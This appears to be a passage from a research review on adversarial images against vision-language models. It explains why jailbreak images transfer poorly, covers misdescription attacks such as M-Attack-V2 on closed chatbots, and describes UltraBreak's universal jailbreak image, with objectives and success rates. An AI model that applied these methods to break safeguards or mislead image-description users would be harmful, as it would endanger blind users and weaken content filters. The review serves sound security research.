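| Image, vector shortcut | 72.5% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Image, token shortcut | 53.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
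| Text string (GCG) | 50.0% | 6.3% | 41.3% |

The failure of the first image is less surprising than the 72.5% makes it look. In a separate experiment with one image per request, images made with the vector shortcut succeeded 70.0% of the time while the shortcut was in place, but never after Chameleon's normal processing was restored. Images that fail on an unmodified copy of the model they were made on can't be expected to work on a different model.

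Images made with the token shortcut are a better test of transfer because they still succeeded 47.5% of the time under normal processing. They also failed to transfer. None worked on Chameleon-30B, and on LLaVA-1.6 the number of successful requests rose by one out of 80.

Chameleon-30B is a difficult target for any attack. It refused 98.8% of the requests before the attack, and the text strings barely affected it either. The contrast between text and images is much clearer on LLaVA-1.6. Optimised text can transfer where images don't, but not reliably. The 41.3% was the best of three text results. A string optimised on one request reached 21.3%, and one optimised on 20 requests reached 7.5%, slightly below the rate with no attack.

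### Two explanations

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images may fail to transfer because the attacker has so many to choose from. A GCG attack that chooses 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 has about $10^{104}$ possible strings. A 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 values, each with 256 possible levels, which gives about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images. A huge number of these may jailbreak any one model, and nothing steers the optimiser towards one that also works on a model outside the attack. This would explain why eight VLMs were no harder to attack than one. However, image classifiers also accept an enormous number of possible images, and attacks on them often transfer, so the number of possible images doesn't by itself explain why attacks on VLMs fail to.

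*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, whose first version appeared in October 2025, offers a geometric explanation. Two models can behave alike while using different internal coordinates, much as two maps can show the same city with north pointing in different directions. An attack on the input they share can affect both models, but an attack on one model's internal vectors transfers only if the other uses similar coordinates. The paper argues that images act like attacks on internal vectors, because each VLM's connector converts images into vectors in its own way.

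The argument starts with a simple network,

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation of the input $x$, a vector of $H$ numbers, and $w$ is the vector that converts this representation into an output. Any invertible matrix $Q$ gives a second network with

$$\tilde{\phi}(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde{w} = Q^{\top}w.$$

The second network computes the same function, because

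$$\tilde{w}\cdot\tilde{\phi}(x) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1}\phi(x) = w\cdot\phi(x).$$

If an attacker changes the input from $x$ to $x+\delta$, both outputs change by the same amount, since the two networks agree on every input. Now suppose the attacker adds a vector $d$ to the representation instead. The first output changes by $w\cdot d$. The second changes by

$$\tilde{w}\cdot d = w\cdot Qd,$$

which is generally a different number.

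To see how much of the harm typically survives, let $Q$ be a random rotation. (The proof also allows reflections.) The most harmful change of a given length $\varepsilon$ points along $w$, so $d = \varepsilon w/\|w\|$. The share of the harm that transfers is

$$R = \frac{w\cdot Qd}{w\cdot d} = \frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \theta\cdot Q\theta, \qquad \theta = \frac{w}{\|w\|}.$$

The rotation sends $\theta$ in a uniformly random direction, so $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the $H$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so $R^2$ averages $1/H$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, which gives $R$ an average of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{H}$. When $H$ is large, $R$ is close to normally distributed. The average size of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

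$$\mathbb{E}|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

Many language models with seven or eight billion parameters have $H = 4096$. For these models, the formula gives about 0.012, so the transferred effect is on average 1.2% as large as the original. Half the time, it pushes the output in the wrong direction. The chance that the transferred effect is at least a tenth as large as the original, in either direction, is below three in a billion.

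The derivation shows that two models can behave identically without sharing a weakness to changes in their internal vectors. The 1.2% figure does not predict the result for any pair of VLMs, because real models differ by more than a random rotation.

### Tests on classifiers, language models and VLMs

The first test of the idea used image classifiers. Universal pixel changes worked about as well on other classifiers as on the one they came from, or slightly less well. Universal changes to the vectors inside a classifier were just as effective on that classifier but didn't transfer, even to models with an identical architecture.

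The language-model experiments used soft prompts, which are sequences of optimised vectors that replace typed words. The experiments covered eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and compared only models whose vectors had the same length. Soft prompts could jailbreak the model they were optimised on but almost never worked on another. The optimisation was also unstable, and success on the original model varied a lot between runs.

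The team also tested closely related models. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets and saved versions along the way, which gave them 13 models including the original. But soft prompts did transfer consistently between these models, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between the models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

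A second measure, CKA, compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another and is unaffected by rotations. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models but also reached 0.99 for some of the independent pairs. If soft prompts failed on those pairs too, transfer requires matching coordinates as well as a similar arrangement, as the theory predicts.

The team then used GCG to optimise one text string on each of eight pairs of Prismatic VLMs, and tried each string, without an image, on the 14 other VLMs in the set. All eight strings transferred, though success varied between targets. Each string was optimised on only two surrogates, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' images had failed to transfer from eight. The targets were therefore vulnerable to some transferred attacks, even though those images had failed.

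The researchers compared the vectors that different VLMs produced for the same 100 pictures. After the connector, no pair of VLMs had similar vectors by cosine similarity. By the last layer of the language model, VLMs built on the same language model had highly similar vectors. CKA after the connector was high for some groups of VLMs, as one would expect if their connectors arrange pictures similarly but in different coordinates.

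Finally, they optimised the vectors that leave the connector instead of the pixels that enter the vision encoder. These attacks bypassed both parts and did transfer between VLMs, which supports the view that the obstacle lies in the connector or before it. But nobody can upload internal vectors to a closed chatbot, and the experiment doesn't show that any picture would produce the same vectors in two different VLMs. Aligning two connectors and then transferring an ordinary image file would have provided stronger evidence.

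### Pixels are also a shared input

The theory doesn't easily explain why image jailbreaks fail to transfer, because models share pixels as an input just as they share words. In the derivation, a change to the input harms both networks equally, even if their internal coordinates differ. Suppose a developer rotated the vectors leaving a VLM's connector, then reversed the rotation before they entered the language model. The rotated vectors would be almost at right angles to the originals, but every adversarial image would work exactly as before. Misaligned connectors therefore can't prevent transfer unless the language models also fail to compensate for the difference.

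That is plausible for VLMs that combine existing parts. Two connectors attached to the same language model can both learn to convey that a picture shows a dog without producing the same vectors, because many different vectors can represent "dog" to the language model. An attacker who adjusts hundreds of thousands of pixel values may push one connector into producing a very unusual combination of vectors, and there is no reason to expect the other connector to produce the same combination. The lack of transfer between one-stage and two-stage VLMs fits this account well. It is therefore reasonable to interpret an image as a change to the representation in these VLMs, but the derivation doesn't prove it.

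The interpretation also has to explain why pixel attacks transferred between image classifiers in the same paper, even though each classifier has its own internal coordinates too. Perhaps classifiers learn similar features because they all learn the same task, while connectors learn more arbitrary ones. The paper suggests something like this but doesn't test it by varying how connectors learn.

Chameleon is harder for the theory to explain because it converts images into discrete tokens, as it does text, and so has no continuous connector. If the 7B and 30B versions convert images into the same tokens, as models from one family usually do, an adversarial image gives both the same input. The theory would then predict transfer at least as good as for text, yet the images had no effect on the larger model. The researchers suggest that Chameleon models also represent images in dissimilar ways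 internally, but they didn't test any fusion models. Because Chameleon-30B has an extreme tendency to refuse, the failed transfer is weak evidence against the theory as well.

Some adversarial images do transfer. M-Attack, for example, produces images that closed models misdescribe, and these images also have to pass through whatever the target uses to read images. Misaligned connectors therefore can't block every kind of adversarial image. They might still block the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues studied, which has to override refusals for many different requests instead of suggesting a particular object or scene.

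A third possible explanation is that attackers optimise images to make the surrogate produce exact words, which makes the images fit that model too closely. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives this explanation and reports successful transfer with a different objective.

### What kind of similarity matters

Schaeffer and colleagues found that transfer requires "highly similar" models but had no precise definition of similarity. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, measured similarity for text models. They tested 33 jailbreak methods on 313 harmful requests, using 20 open language models of 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. To measure how similar two models were, they found the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 harmless prompts in each model's internal space,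 then compared how much the two models' lists of neighbours overlapped.

A jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity seems to be sufficient but not necessary for text jailbreaks to transfer. Similarity and transfer were more strongly related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

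The team also made models more similar deliberately, by training one to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The training data included some of the imitating model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. Jailbreaks made on the imitating model then transferred better to the model it had imitated. This is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that increasing similarity can increase transfer. The published version, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, also reports that jailbreaks giving the model a persona transfer far more often than those written in code.

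Imitation could be a practical problem for closed models, since anyone with query access can train a surrogate on their harmless answers. None of these studies tested this with images. The closest recent work, *Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), still lists weak transfer as a limitation of existing jailbreak images, and its own method learns from the target models' responses.

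It isn't clear that imitation would help image jailbreaks transfer as much as text jailbreaks. Angell and colleagues' measure ignores rotations, because rotating a set of vectors doesn't change which ones are neighbours. This doesn't matter for text jailbreaks, since both models receive the same words. But if the geometric theory is right about images, two VLMs' vectors could have the same neighbours and an image that jailbreaks one model could still fail on the other, because their connectors use different coordinates. A surrogate would have to match the target's internal vectors, and it might not learn to do that from the target's written answers alone.

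Models might also become more similar as they grow, without anyone intending it. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that their internal representations will converge, even across different kinds of data. The geometric theory implies that adversarial images might then start to transfer. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, provide some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. They found that no linear mapping aligns existing representations of images with those of language, and they expect this to persist at any scale. But their result compares vision with language, while transfer depends on how two VLMs represent the same image, so the VLMs could still converge with each other.

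### Results that would refute the geometric explanation

If the geometric explanation is right, an adversarial image should transfer between two VLMs when their connectors are aligned and fail otherwise. To test this, researchers could take two VLMs with the same vision encoder and language model but different connectors. They would optimise images on the first VLM and try them on the second, then retrain the second connector to produce the same vectors as the first for ordinary pictures and try the images again. As a control, every test would include the typed request with an unmodified image. The judge would count only answers that were harmful and useful.

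If the jailbreak images still failed to transfer after the connectors produced matching vectors for ordinary pictures, that match would not be enough for transfer. The connectors might still produce different vectors for adversarial images, so the researchers would need to compare those too. If those vectors also matched and the attack still failed, differences between the connectors would not explain the failure in these models.

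Reliable transfer between VLMs with misaligned connectors would refute the claim that transfer requires aligned connectors. Researchers could test this by restricting the image, for example to a small patch or a smooth pattern, without changing the connectors. If transfer improved, the attacker's excessive freedom in choosing the image would explain the failures better than the connectors' geometry does.

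## Transferred images that change what a model sees

Schaeffer and colleagues found that their jailbreak images almost never worked on a model they hadn't attacked directly. But adversarial images that make a model misdescribe a picture often do work on closed models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog, and mentioned elephants when describing an altered picture of a pizza.

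Those are selected examples, but several papers have measured how often such attacks succeed, and some of the rates exceed 90%. These measurements are the strongest evidence that pixel changes computed on open models can control how a closed model describes an image, but they are not evidence of jailbreaks, because a model has no reason to refuse to describe an ordinary picture.

### Copying the features of another picture

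The attacker starts with an ordinary image $I$ and chooses a goal image $J$, which shows what the model should report. The aim is to change $I$ so slightly that people still see the original picture, while vision encoders turn it into vectors, or features, like those of $J$. The attacker can't see the closed model's encoder, so the optimisation uses several open encoders $E_1, \dots, E_m$ instead:

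$$\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(E_j(I+\delta),\, E_j(J)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most of these papers set the pixel budget $\epsilon$, the most any colour value can change, to 16 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about 6% of the range.

The open encoders are mostly versions of CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar vectors. The objective doesn't involve a language model, a question or an answer. By contrast, Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their images to make whole VLMs give particular harmful answers.

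### From open models to Bard

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presented an early version of this attack, now known as AttackVLM. The attacker could change the image but not the user's question, and tried to make the model give a specific false description. In one example, the open model BLIP-2 described a picture of an avocado-shaped chair as a drawing of a sports car.

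The team compared two methods of altering an image. The first moved the image's features towards those of a written description, and the second towards those of a picture generated from that description. On one CLIP encoder, the first method's image had a similarity of 0.57 to the description. The second method's image had a similarity of 0.30, about the same as the generated picture itself (0.31). An altered photograph that matches a description much better than a picture of what it describes has probably exploited a quirk of the encoder. The second method transferred better to other models, despite its lower score.

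Zhao, Pang and colleagues also improved their images by querying the target model. Let $F$ measure how closely the model's reply to an image $x$ matches the wanted description. The attacker can't compute the gradient of $F$, but can estimate it by adding small random changes $u_n$ and seeing which ones help:

$$\nabla F(x) \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[F(x+\sigma u_n) - F(x)\big]\,u_n.$$

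Here $N$ is the number of random changes and $\sigma$ is their size. Each optimisation step needs a new batch of queries. The later attacks on closed models described below do not need these queries.

The first well-known test on a commercial chatbot was Dong and colleagues' *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), which tested the predecessor of Gemini. The project's code page, *Attack Bard* (2023), reports that an attack on the surrogates' image features made Bard describe 22% of the images wrongly, compared with 0% for unaltered images. An attack on the surrogates' text descriptions made it describe 10% wrongly. The team's images also misled GPT-4V 45% of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%.

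The Bard study counted any wrong description as a success. Making a model report something specific is harder. *Chain of Attack* (2024) found that large VLMs were much easier to push into unrelated answers than into chosen ones. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reran the Bard study's method with goal images, and the method succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4o, 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. AttackVLM succeeded at most 2% of the time on each model.

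### Why earlier images failed

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the pixel changes in failed images were spread almost evenly and contained little recognisable detail. The models gave vague replies, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", in 6–21% of failures on GPT-4o and 45–76% of failures on Gemini 2.0 Flash, depending on the attack. In those cases, the changes had affected what the model reported without conveying the goal image.

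The team's own attack, M-Attack, adds random cropping. At each step, it cuts out part of the altered image, enlarges it to full size, and moves the features of that crop towards those of the goal image or a crop of it. For one pair of crops $T$ and $T'$, the objective becomes

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(E_j(T(I+\delta)),\, E_j(T'(J))\big),$$

and the attack draws new crops at every step. A pattern that affects an encoder only when it sits at an exact position in the frame is now of little use, because the position keeps changing. The changes have to suggest the goal image at many positions and sizes. They gradually form recognisable details, especially near the centre, where most of the crops overlap.

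The team also tried matching the whole altered image to the whole goal image, which produced the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on closed models. AttackVLM's comparison was consistent with this. Beyond some point, a closer match on the surrogates mostly reflects features that other encoders don't share. Cropping the altered image was essential, but cropping the goal image made little difference. Rotating or shifting the altered image also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not.

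With a pixel budget of 16, M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An attack counted as a success if the model's description resembled the goal image, even if it left out parts of the scene. People had labelled each goal image with a few keywords, such as "kid, eating, cake", and GPT-4o's description matched all of them only 13% of the time.

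### M-Attack-V2 on current models

Those models are now old, and the best evidence on current ones comes from *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their attack, M-Attack-V2, fixes a problem with random crops. Most vision encoders divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so moving a crop by a few pixels changes the contents of every patch. The team found that even when successive crops mostly overlapped, their gradients were almost at right angles, which made much of each optimisation step noise.

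M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients from $K$ crops before each step. If a single crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$, and the crops' deviations from the mean gradient have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

If the deviations are uncorrelated, averaging ten crops cuts their variance to a tenth. Any correlated part remains no matter how many crops are averaged. The attack also matches the image to a few pictures similar to the goal image, reuses gradients from earlier steps, and combines four CLIP encoders with different patch sizes.

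The table shows attack success rates. The researchers used 100 pairs of images for every column except the one marked 1,000 pairs.

| Target model | M-Attack, budget 16 | M-Attack-V2, budget 16 | M-Attack-V2, budget 16, 1,000 pairs | M-Attack-V2, budget 8 | M-Attack-V2, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 51% | 20% |
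| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 49% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | not run | not run | not run |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 98% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 69% | 20% |

The target model describes both the altered image and the goal image, and GPT-6.1 Sol rates how similar the two descriptions are. An attack succeeds if the rating is above 0.3 out of 1. This threshold is low, but attacks rarely pass it by accident. AttackVLM's success rate was at most 5% on each of the six models. On the stricter keyword measure, M-Attack-V2 got every keyword into the description 20% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 16% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

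The results from 100 pairs are also imprecise, since chance alone gives a standard error of about five points at a true rate of 60%. The full attack scored 76% on GPT-6 Luna in the main comparison but 58% in the paper's ablation, although both used the same pixel budget. The rates from 1,000 pairs are more reliable and suggest that M-Attack-V2 succeeds slightly more than half the time on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

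The attack also depends heavily on the pixel budget. At a budget of 16, participants who were asked to look for altered images identified 42% of them and correctly recognised 98% of the unaltered ones. At a budget of 8, they identified 27% of the altered images. At 4, the attack succeeded no more than 20% of the time on any of the GPT-6 models or on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Fooling both a person and a GPT-6 model is therefore much harder than the headline figures suggest.

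The success rate also depends on which surrogates are used. Adding InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM, and DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, raised it to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol, so 60% is not an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

### Whether the ranking of models holds

Two other 2026 papers tested M-Attack-V2 alongside newer attacks. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) filter fine-grained patterns out of the surrogates' gradients because they think these patterns are specific to each encoder. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) match groups of image patches as well as the overall features, and vary the brightness and colour balance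 during optimisation. Both papers used 1,000 pairs of images, a budget of 16 and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5.

| Attack and models tested | GPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% |
| Yuan and colleagues' attack on the same models | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash | 32.3% | 66.9% | 55.3% |
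| Jia and colleagues' attack on the same models | 61.4% | 75.6% | 81.2% |

The GPT model was the hardest target in every row, as it was in the M-Attack-V2 paper. Whether Claude or Gemini was harder to attack depended on the method. The differences between companies' models may shrink as attacks improve, since Jia and colleagues nearly doubled M-Attack-V2's success rate on GPT-5.6 Sol using the same surrogates. M-Attack-V2's success rates of 32% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol come from two papers that used different thresholds, judges and surrogates, so they don't show that OpenAI's newer model is more vulnerable.

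The ranking has reversed since 2025. The original M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On newer models, it succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The first paper used GPT-4o as the judge and the second used GPT-6.1 Sol, but a more lenient or stricter judge would have moved both companies' figures in the same direction. The companies don't publish the details of their vision encoders, so outsiders can't tell whether new encoders, new training or something else caused the reversal. A company's models can become much more vulnerable to an existing attack from one generation to the next, even as they become more capable.

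More reasoning does little to protect models from these attacks. Yuan and colleagues found that turning on reasoning changed their attack's success rate by less than three percentage points on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-5 100% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% at high effort. OpenAI's o3 sometimes detected something odd in an image and zoomed in on it, but still gave an answer close to the content of the goal image. This is probably because the false content is already in the visual features when the model starts to reason, and the model has no other view of the image to check them against.

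### Why false objects transfer when jailbreaks do not

The results can be reconciled with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding because the two kinds of attack exploit different parts of a VLM. Companies train vision encoders on broadly similar images and text, so the encoders learn many of the same features of dogs, elephants and scissors. An attacker who alters an image to produce those features in several open encoders has a good chance of affecting a closed one. The attack doesn't depend on how the language model responds to requests, as long as the model reports what its encoder detects.

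However, the encoders share only some of their features. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP encoders with one, M-Attack-V2's success rate fell to 7% on GPT-5.4, 13% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 7% on Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks that combine similar encoders also transfer poorly if the target's encoder differs from them. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' tests on older models, two CLIP encoders with 14-pixel patches gave a success rate of 94% on GPT-4o but 6% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while two with 32-pixel patches gave 79% on GPT-4o and 70% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes weak transfer to matching only the encoder's final layer, which overfits the image to the surrogate.

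*Grounding-Driven Attack* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides transfer into two steps. The changes to the image must first affect the target's vision encoder, and the affected features must then alter what the language model writes. The paper compares the fifth of image patches that mattered most to each model. For a CLIP encoder and the open VLM LLaVA-1.5, the overlap (patches in both sets divided by patches in either) was 0.11, which is what two random selections of a fifth would give ($0.04/0.36 \approx 0.11$). Patches chosen for their relevance to a caption of the image overlapped more with LLaVA's, at 0.22.

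This suggests that attacks transfer better when they target the content of a picture rather than the regions one encoder weights most. Zhang, Bai and colleagues concentrated their changes on the regions relevant to the caption and made GPT-5.4 misdescribe 81.7% of images with an average pixel budget of only 8. Any sufficiently wrong description counted as a success, which helps explain why this rate is much higher than the 44.5% in the table above.

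A jailbreak image has to make the model comply with a request, not just change what it sees. Developers train every connector to pass on what an ordinary photograph shows, such as a dog, whatever internal coordinates the connector uses. But no ordinary photograph means "comply with this request", so there is no reason to expect encoders to share a feature for it. The attacker may have to rely on quirks of one connector and language model, which would explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' images failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same vision encoder.

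This explanation fits both sets of results, but none of these papers tests it directly. The studies differ in method as well as aim. M-Attack and its successors use random crops, which greatly improve transfer, while Schaeffer and colleagues lacked the computing power for more elaborate optimisation. A controlled experiment would make two sets of images with the same surrogate VLMs, crops and pixel budget, one aimed at a false description and the other at compliance with harmful requests. If only the first set transferred, the difference in aim would explain the earlier results. If both did, the earlier jailbreak images probably failed because of how the researchers optimised them.

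### What misdescription can do by itself

A user who wants a chatbot to break its rules gains little from making it mistake a panda for a dog, so the attacker has to be someone else, who can alter an image before it reaches the user's model. The people most at risk are those who can't check a description against the picture, such as blind users of an image-description app. The error can also last beyond the first answer. When Zhao, Pang and colleagues asked the open model MiniGPT-4 follow-up questions about an altered image, its later answers were also about the false content.

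Altered images could also cause a vision model that screens uploads to let through pictures it should block. Bard had filters for faces and toxic images, and *Attack Bard* reports that altered images got past the toxicity filter 36% of the time. Zhao, Pang and colleagues warn that an attacker could also mislead a VLM that controls software or a robot into taking unauthorised actions. Their experiments covered descriptions and answers to questions, so they don't show how often a false description would lead to a harmful action.

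Zhao, Li and colleagues also tested their attack on chest X-rays. The altered X-rays made GPT-4o report the goal image 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 95% and Claude 3.7 83%. But the goal images, as in the main experiments, came from a general collection of photographs, and a doctor would immediately notice if a model described an X-ray as an everyday scene. A plausible but wrong diagnosis would be much harder to catch. It might also be harder to produce, because the attack would have to change a small medical detail while leaving the rest of the description intact.

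## Transferred images that make another model comply

Misdescription attacks often transfer to closed models, but Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't get jailbreak images to transfer even to unrelated open ones. They suggested that attackers might need to restrict the image more tightly or optimise it differently. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, published in February 2026, describes an attack called UltraBreak that does both. The paper reports that one image, optimised on one open surrogate, made many different harmful requests more likely to succeed on other developers' models.

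### Rewarding similar answers

Most earlier attacks chose a fixed answer, often beginning with "Sure", and looked for an image that made the surrogate likely to write exactly those words. This objective gives no credit for equally compliant answers, such as one that skips the opening and starts a numbered list. The UltraBreak paper argues that requiring exact words fits the image too closely to the surrogate.

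UltraBreak compares word vectors instead. At position $t$ of the answer, the surrogate gives each token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_t(v)$. If $w_v$ is the vector for that token, the surrogate's average prediction is

$$\mu_t = \sum_v p_t(v)\, w_v.$$

Let $e_j$ be the vector for the $j$-th token of the wanted answer, with a little random noise added. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the loss is

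$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(1-\cos\big(\mu_t,\ \sum_{j\ge t} a_{tj}\,e_j\big)\Big).$$

The weights $a_{tj}$ add up to 1 for each position. They cover the current token and all later ones, so the surrogate gets some credit for moving straight to the content. An attention mechanism sets the weights, favouring tokens whose vectors and positions are close to the current prediction.

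The spread of the weights affects how the surrogate begins its answer. When all the weight was on the current token, the surrogate began with "Sure" 100% of the time. With a moderate spread, some of the probability moved to other useful openings, such as the number 1. With too wide a spread, the most likely first token was a comma, which appears later in the wanted answer but doesn't help the attacker. The loss only compares the vectors of individual tokens, so it rewards loosely similar meaning and doesn't measure whether the whole answer is harmful or coherent.

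### Restricting the image

The full objective also limits which images can succeed:

$$\min_x\ \sum_{(q,y)} \mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sem}}(A(x),q,y)\big] + \lambda\,\text{TV}(x).$$

Each pair $(q,y)$ is a harmful request and the answer the attacker wants, and $A$ randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image $x$. The total variation, $\text{TV}(x)$, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ weights this term. Patterns that work only at one exact position or depend on fine noise therefore score badly. M-Attack's random crops serve the same purpose in misdescription attacks.

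These restrictions make the optimisation harder. With an exact-words objective, the search tends to get stuck in poor solutions, while the new loss changes more smoothly as the image changes. In an ablation on SafeBench, the average attack success rate on four models other than the surrogate was 52.0% with the new loss alone, 55.8% with the restrictions alone and 71.8% with both. On the surrogate, the unrestricted image had the highest success rate, 89.8% compared with 81.6% for the full method, as expected if it had overfitted.

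Without restrictions, the optimised image looks like noise. Random shifts and rotations produce shapes that resemble letters, and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels makes the shapes smoother and easier to recognise. Letters stay legible when moved or tilted, and developers train VLMs to read text, so the team thinks these shapes are cues that many models respond to in similar ways. This could also explain why the image transfers between models with different connectors, since every connector has to pass on written text.

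The team didn't test this explanation by asking the models to transcribe the shapes or by replacing the shapes with ordinary writing. If ordinary writing worked as well, UltraBreak would be closer to a typographic attack than to the images that Schaeffer and colleagues studied.

### What UltraBreak's image adds

The team optimised the image on a surrogate model, Qwen2-VL-7B, using 50 SafeBench questions. They tested it on 315 other questions, leaving out legal, financial and health advice. The judge, a classifier from HarmBench, counted only answers that provided the harmful content.

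UltraBreak also rewords the typed request and tells the model how to begin its answer, so the fairest baseline is the same typed prompt without the image. The team ran this baseline on four of the five target models. The table shows attack success rates on SafeBench.

| Target model | Plain request | UltraBreak's text, no image | Same text, unrestricted image | Full UltraBreak | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
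| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 51.1% | 49.2% | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.3% | 12.4% | 27.3% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 80.3% | 92.1% | 83.8% | 88.3% | 47.9% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.4% | not run | not run | 67.9% | 73.0% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 46.0% | 7.6% | 47.6% | 66.0% | 88.3% |
| Average | 40.6% | | | 71.1% | 66.5% |

UltraBreak raised the average from 40.6% to 71.1%, slightly above FigStep's 66.5%, although FigStep did better on Kimi-VL and GLM-4.1V. UltraBreak uses the same image for every request, while FigStep needs a new one each time.

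The image's contribution varies a lot between models. On LLaVA-1.6, the text alone did slightly better than the text with the image. On GLM-4.1V, the image appears to add 58 points, but an unrestricted image added 40. Much of the gain may therefore come from attaching any image at all, though the team didn't test a blank image.

The clearest evidence that the image matters comes from AdvBench, a set of 520 mostly blatant requests. On Qwen2.5-VL, UltraBreak's text succeeded 0.4% of the time alone, 2.3% with an unrestricted image and 35.8% with the final image. On GLM-4.1V, the rates were 2.1%, 9.4% and 30.0%. The image also did more than replace refusals with nonsense, since a second judge, which rates how specific and convincing answers are from 0 to 1, gave the full attack an average of 0.27 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 on GLM-4.1V, compared with 0.02 for plain requests on both models.

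The evidence on closed models is weaker. The team tested three small commercial models on a set of requests that excluded the most harmful ones, and then tested two frontier models on a different set.

| Target model | Plain request | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5 | 24.0% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% | 20.0% |

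The average success rate on the three small models rose from 20.0% to 32.3%. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so successes rose from about 30 to 48 across all three. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase, but the reworded text might. The team didn't test that text without the image on any commercial model. The attack produced about one more success on GPT-5 and about five fewer on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

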